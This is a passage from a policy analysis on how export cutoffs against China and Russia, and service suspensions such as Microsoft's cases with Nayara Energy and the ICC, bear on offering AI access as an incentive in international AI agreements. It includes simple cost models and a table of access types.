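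| Egorov and colleagues | Bans on 36% of imports, Russia, 2022–2023 | Not measured | Revenue −14% |

There is fairly good evidence that cutoffs increase efforts to innovate in China. Research spending rose after both the narrow rule of 2007 and the later listings, although subsidies paid for part of the increase. There is no comparable evidence for Russia. Sanctioned firms there received extra capital after 2014, but that is a measure of government support rather than of the firms' own efforts to innovate.

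Sales fell more when firms lost access to more foreign goods and technology. They fell by about 3 percent when firms lost certain goods, 14 percent when firms had relied on a wide range of banned imports, and 58 percent when firms lost easy access to nearly all American technology. The countries, years and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the order makes sense because a manufacturer can work around one missing machine more easily than it can replace its machines, software and research partners all at once.

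Capability is the hardest to judge, because no study tested whether affected firms could make what they had lost. The extra patents by Chinese suppliers are the best sign of acceleration, since those firms were working on the restricted goods. For Russia, the missing output and the fall in rail deliveries suggest that firms lost capability, at least until the end of 2023. To find out whether such losses last, researchers would need to compare the accuracy, reliability and cost of the substitutes with those of the original products several years after the cutoff.

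## What the record implies for offering AI access in return for joining an agreement

Under several proposals for international AI agreements, a state would limit AI development on its territory, or let inspectors check what its data centres are doing, in return for access to advanced models, computing power or some of the money they earn. If it broke the agreement, it would lose that access. The suppliers would in effect be threatening a digital cutoff, so the experience of China and Russia gives some idea of how members might respond.

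*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) explains why suppliers might offer such a deal. All countries would be safer if everyone followed common standards, but each has a reason to ignore them, especially if it fears that they will hold back its own AI industry. A reward for taking part gives it a reason to comply. The reward could also slow a race between countries, because a state that is sure of its share may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a race it could lose. This works only if the state believes the promise, and governments often break promises of this kind. For example, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

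### What three proposals say about losing access

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity set aside for a country's own use, training or cash. A central organisation would write the safety standards, members would put them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. Members that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

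O'Keefe also sees a danger in being too generous, because a state might accept chips and a model's parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient without helping it defect.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has published a much stricter text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under this draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and only under international supervision. Non-parties would have no access at all. The draft includes a dispute-settlement process intended to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions". According to its annotations, the nuclear precedent has limits: India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving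 it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment freely and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive, and staying outside steadily less so. He says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but sets out no procedure for withdrawing access from a member that stopped meeting the standards.

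A country deciding whether to join would want to know who could take its access away, on what evidence and with how much warning. O'Keefe describes ways to detect violations but not how members would decide whether to expel a country. The treaty draft at least has provisions for disputes.

### When it pays to keep an alternative

The threat to withdraw access enforces the agreement, but it also gives members a reason to build their own AI. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows when they would.

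Suppose that keeping a domestic alternative ready costs a country 10 a year. If a supplier cuts the country off, the damage is 200 without the alternative and 40 with it, so the alternative saves 160 per cutoff. If the yearly risk of a cutoff is *p*, the alternative saves an average of 160*p* a year. That exceeds its yearly cost of 10 when *p* is above 6.25 percent, which is an average of one cutoff every 16 years.

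The alternative also weakens the agreement. Suppose the country could gain 100 by secretly training a forbidden model, and that the other members would certainly find out. Without an alternative, it would then lose 200, so it would be better off complying. If the alternative reduced that loss to 40, the country would come out 60 ahead by cheating, even if it had built the alternative purely as insurance.

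A country that intends to keep the agreement need not fear a penalty that applies only to violators, but it does need protection against cutoffs imposed for other reasons. There have been many of these, such as the 2025 halt to sales of chip-design software, which applied to ordinary Chinese customers regardless of what they had done.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways suppliers could misuse an agreement. Suppliers could wait until a country's economy and public services depended on their AI, then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed an unrelated policy. Or they could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction if the country signed the agreement.

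Large powers would face a similar problem with each other. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. A critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, objects that the arrangement would make it fairly easy for either country to cripple the other's economy, though doing so would later hurt its own. Each country's leaders would know that the other country might do this for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

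Each cutoff that seems arbitrary can raise other countries' estimates of their own risk. In the example, a country that puts the risk at 4 percent would not build an alternative, but it would start building one if it saw a supplier cut off someone else and raised its estimate to 8 percent. A threat alone may be enough to prompt building, as Huawei's preparations before 2019 suggest.

Cheaper models also make an alternative worthwhile at a lower risk of cutoff. A country can now download a Chinese open-weight model instead of training its own, and pay only for the chips and staff to run it. If this lowers the yearly cost from 10 to 4, the alternative pays for itself once the yearly risk of a cutoff reaches 2.5 percent, or one cutoff in 40 years.

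### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

Two disputes in 2025 involved customers outside China and Russia, and both began with sanctions unrelated to how the customer used its software.

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams messaging, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

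Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email and sued Microsoft in Delhi. It argued that Microsoft had acted solely on its own reading of European sanctions and set "a dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). On 28 July the Delhi High Court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service to Nayara with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

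Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara then withdrew its case. According to WorldECR (2025), the court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns.

The damage seems to have been small. Nayara said afterwards that its business had continued without disruption and its data was intact, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. The refinery cut production around that time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

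In this case, an American company stopped serving an Indian one because of a European law. If the US government had promised India access, that promise would not have covered this cutoff unless it also bound the supplier and the other governments whose laws the supplier follows.

The second dispute concerned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May, the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

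Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's actions had in no way included ending services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Smith's statement is about the court as a whole, so it is compatible with Khan losing his account.

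It is still unclear who decided to turn off Khan's email. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told a British parliamentary committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft later asked the committee to change the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

The court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. The US government was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole institution, which could have affected its use of American technology. The Dutch government hosts the court but has no say over American sanctions, so it could not guarantee continued service. In Germany, heise online's *Criminal Court* called the affair a wake-up call and quoted critics who said alternatives were urgently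 needed.

Nayara went back to Microsoft, while the ICC prepared to leave after one employee lost his account. This fits the example above, since Nayara had quickly recovered its services and could return to a court in its own country, while the ICC had reason to expect something worse and no court that could stop it. But both organisations were replacing office software, which is easy to substitute, and an advanced AI model would be much harder to replace.

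Companies can also withdraw services when no sanctions require it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing newspaper allegations. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Any government that offers AI access as part of an agreement would have to limit companies' freedom to withdraw it, or the recipient would be relying on a company's judgement as well as the government's promise.

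### Why many states might accept the risk

The offer could well work anyway, because most states could not realistically build an alternative. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that computing for a single leading training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so many governments would struggle even to run someone else's model at scale. If an alternative costs such a country 100 a year instead of 10, it pays for itself only when the yearly risk of a cutoff exceeds 62.5 percent.

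China's experience supports this argument, since even its largest companies needed years to build substitutes and still lack some. A smaller country would have less money, fewer engineers and a smaller home market, and it would suffer most of the damage from a cutoff before a replacement was ready.

Mid-sized economies could pool their resources. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that European and other "bridge powers" could probably assemble enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. Keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. The partners would also depend on each other, so a joint project would spread the risk of a cutoff without removing it.

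Access to AI may also become more valuable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's and notes that a state's incentives to sign may depend heavily on that gap. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing soldiers from the Second World War. Few governments would risk being that outmatched to become technologically self-reliant.

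A growing gap doesn't always discourage substitution, though. Suppose that better AI doubles the damage from a cutoff to 400. If a domestic alternative still prevents four-fifths of the damage, it is worth having once the risk of a cutoff exceeds 3.1 percent, half the original figure. If the alternative has fallen so far behind that the damage would still be 340 with it, the risk has to exceed 16.7 percent. The argument depends on how useful a second-rate model would be in an emergency. It might be good enough to keep a tax office running but of little use against an enemy's best cyberweapons.

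Unlike most states, China has its own models and a growing chip industry, and the US government already denies it the best American chips, so there is little access left to withdraw. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US government must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both sides. The Chinese government has turned away many of the Nvidia chips it could have had, so more access to American AI would hardly be enough to persuade it to join.

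Smaller states could use Chinese AI even though they couldn't build its equivalent themselves. A country that lost access to American models could download a Chinese one and fall only several months behind, if current estimates of the gap are right. It would then lose the benefit of those months of progress, which is far less than the benefit of having AI at all. O'Keefe expected in 2024 that an American-led agreement might have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions. According to Dennis and colleagues, China already promises poorer countries, in its own plan for governing AI, help with infrastructure and access to AI products.

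A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and suppliers have more power over chips than over models. O'Keefe calculates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Russia turned to Chinese processors after losing Taiwanese ones, but Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips for customers in China. For now, withholding chips would hurt a small state more than withholding models, but the suppliers' advantage will shrink as Chinese production grows.

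The threat would be stronger if China helped enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. If both withheld new models and chips, a smaller country could not get them elsewhere, though it could keep the open-weight models it had already downloaded. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan that would extend enforcement beyond the founders. An international body would certify states, which could then keep their certificates only by restricting trade in AI products with uncertified states.

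A ban also has to be hard to evade. Rhodium Group argues that the United States cannot have a coherent China policy without closing the routes for smuggled chips and unregulated remote access. An agreement would also need to close such routes, because expulsion would matter little to a state that could buy what it needs through an intermediary.

### Access that suppliers can and cannot take back

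How much leverage a supplier keeps depends on what it hands over:

| Form of access | How the supplier ends it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Closes the account | Answers it has saved |
| Rented computing | Closes the account | Models and data it has copied elsewhere |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Stops deliveries, spare parts and support | Working chips, which gradually wear out and fall behind |
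| Downloaded model | Withholds the next version | The current model, as long as it has chips to run it |

Hosted models make an agreement easiest to enforce, because the supplier can watch for misuse, limit what a customer does, and end the service within minutes. They are also the least reassuring to a country considering joining. If it runs its hospitals on such a model, it could lose access just as quickly in a dispute unrelated to the agreement.

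A cutoff penalizes a country more slowly if its chips are on its own soil. If the country has to replace a fifth of its chips each year, it would still have 80 percent of them a year after a cutoff and 40 percent after three years. That would give its leaders time to negotiate or find another supplier, but also to train a model that the agreement forbids.

A supplier could shorten that time by building controls into the chips to prevent certain uses. O'Keefe calls this idea speculative, and Dennis and colleagues say it needs substantial research. The controls would also bring back the fear that local chips were meant to remove. Some buyers would probably object strongly, as Chinese officials did over Nvidia's H20.

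A downloaded model gives the recipient the most security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop a model together, and considers offering it through a central service. Dennis and colleagues recognise that members may want the parameters themselves, partly because running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient, but point out that nobody could then restrict its use if it turned out to be dangerous.

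Measures that reassure the recipient therefore weaken the penalty. Yet a supplier that gives up some of its leverage may end up with more than one that tries to keep it all. Suppose the country in the example thinks the risk of a cutoff is 10 percent a year. If it has only a hosted model, it will build its own alternative, which reduces the damage from a cutoff from 200 to 40. If the supplier also gives it an older model to keep, the damage falls to 80 without an alternative. Building one would then prevent only another 40 in damage, which would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 25 percent. The country therefore doesn't build one, and the supplier can still threaten it with a loss of 80 instead of 40.

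This depends on the numbers, and a country that values independence for its own sake might build an alternative anyway. It also works only with models that are safe to give away permanently. The agreement would have to offer the most dangerous systems only through hosted access, where a recipient has the most reason to fear a cutoff.
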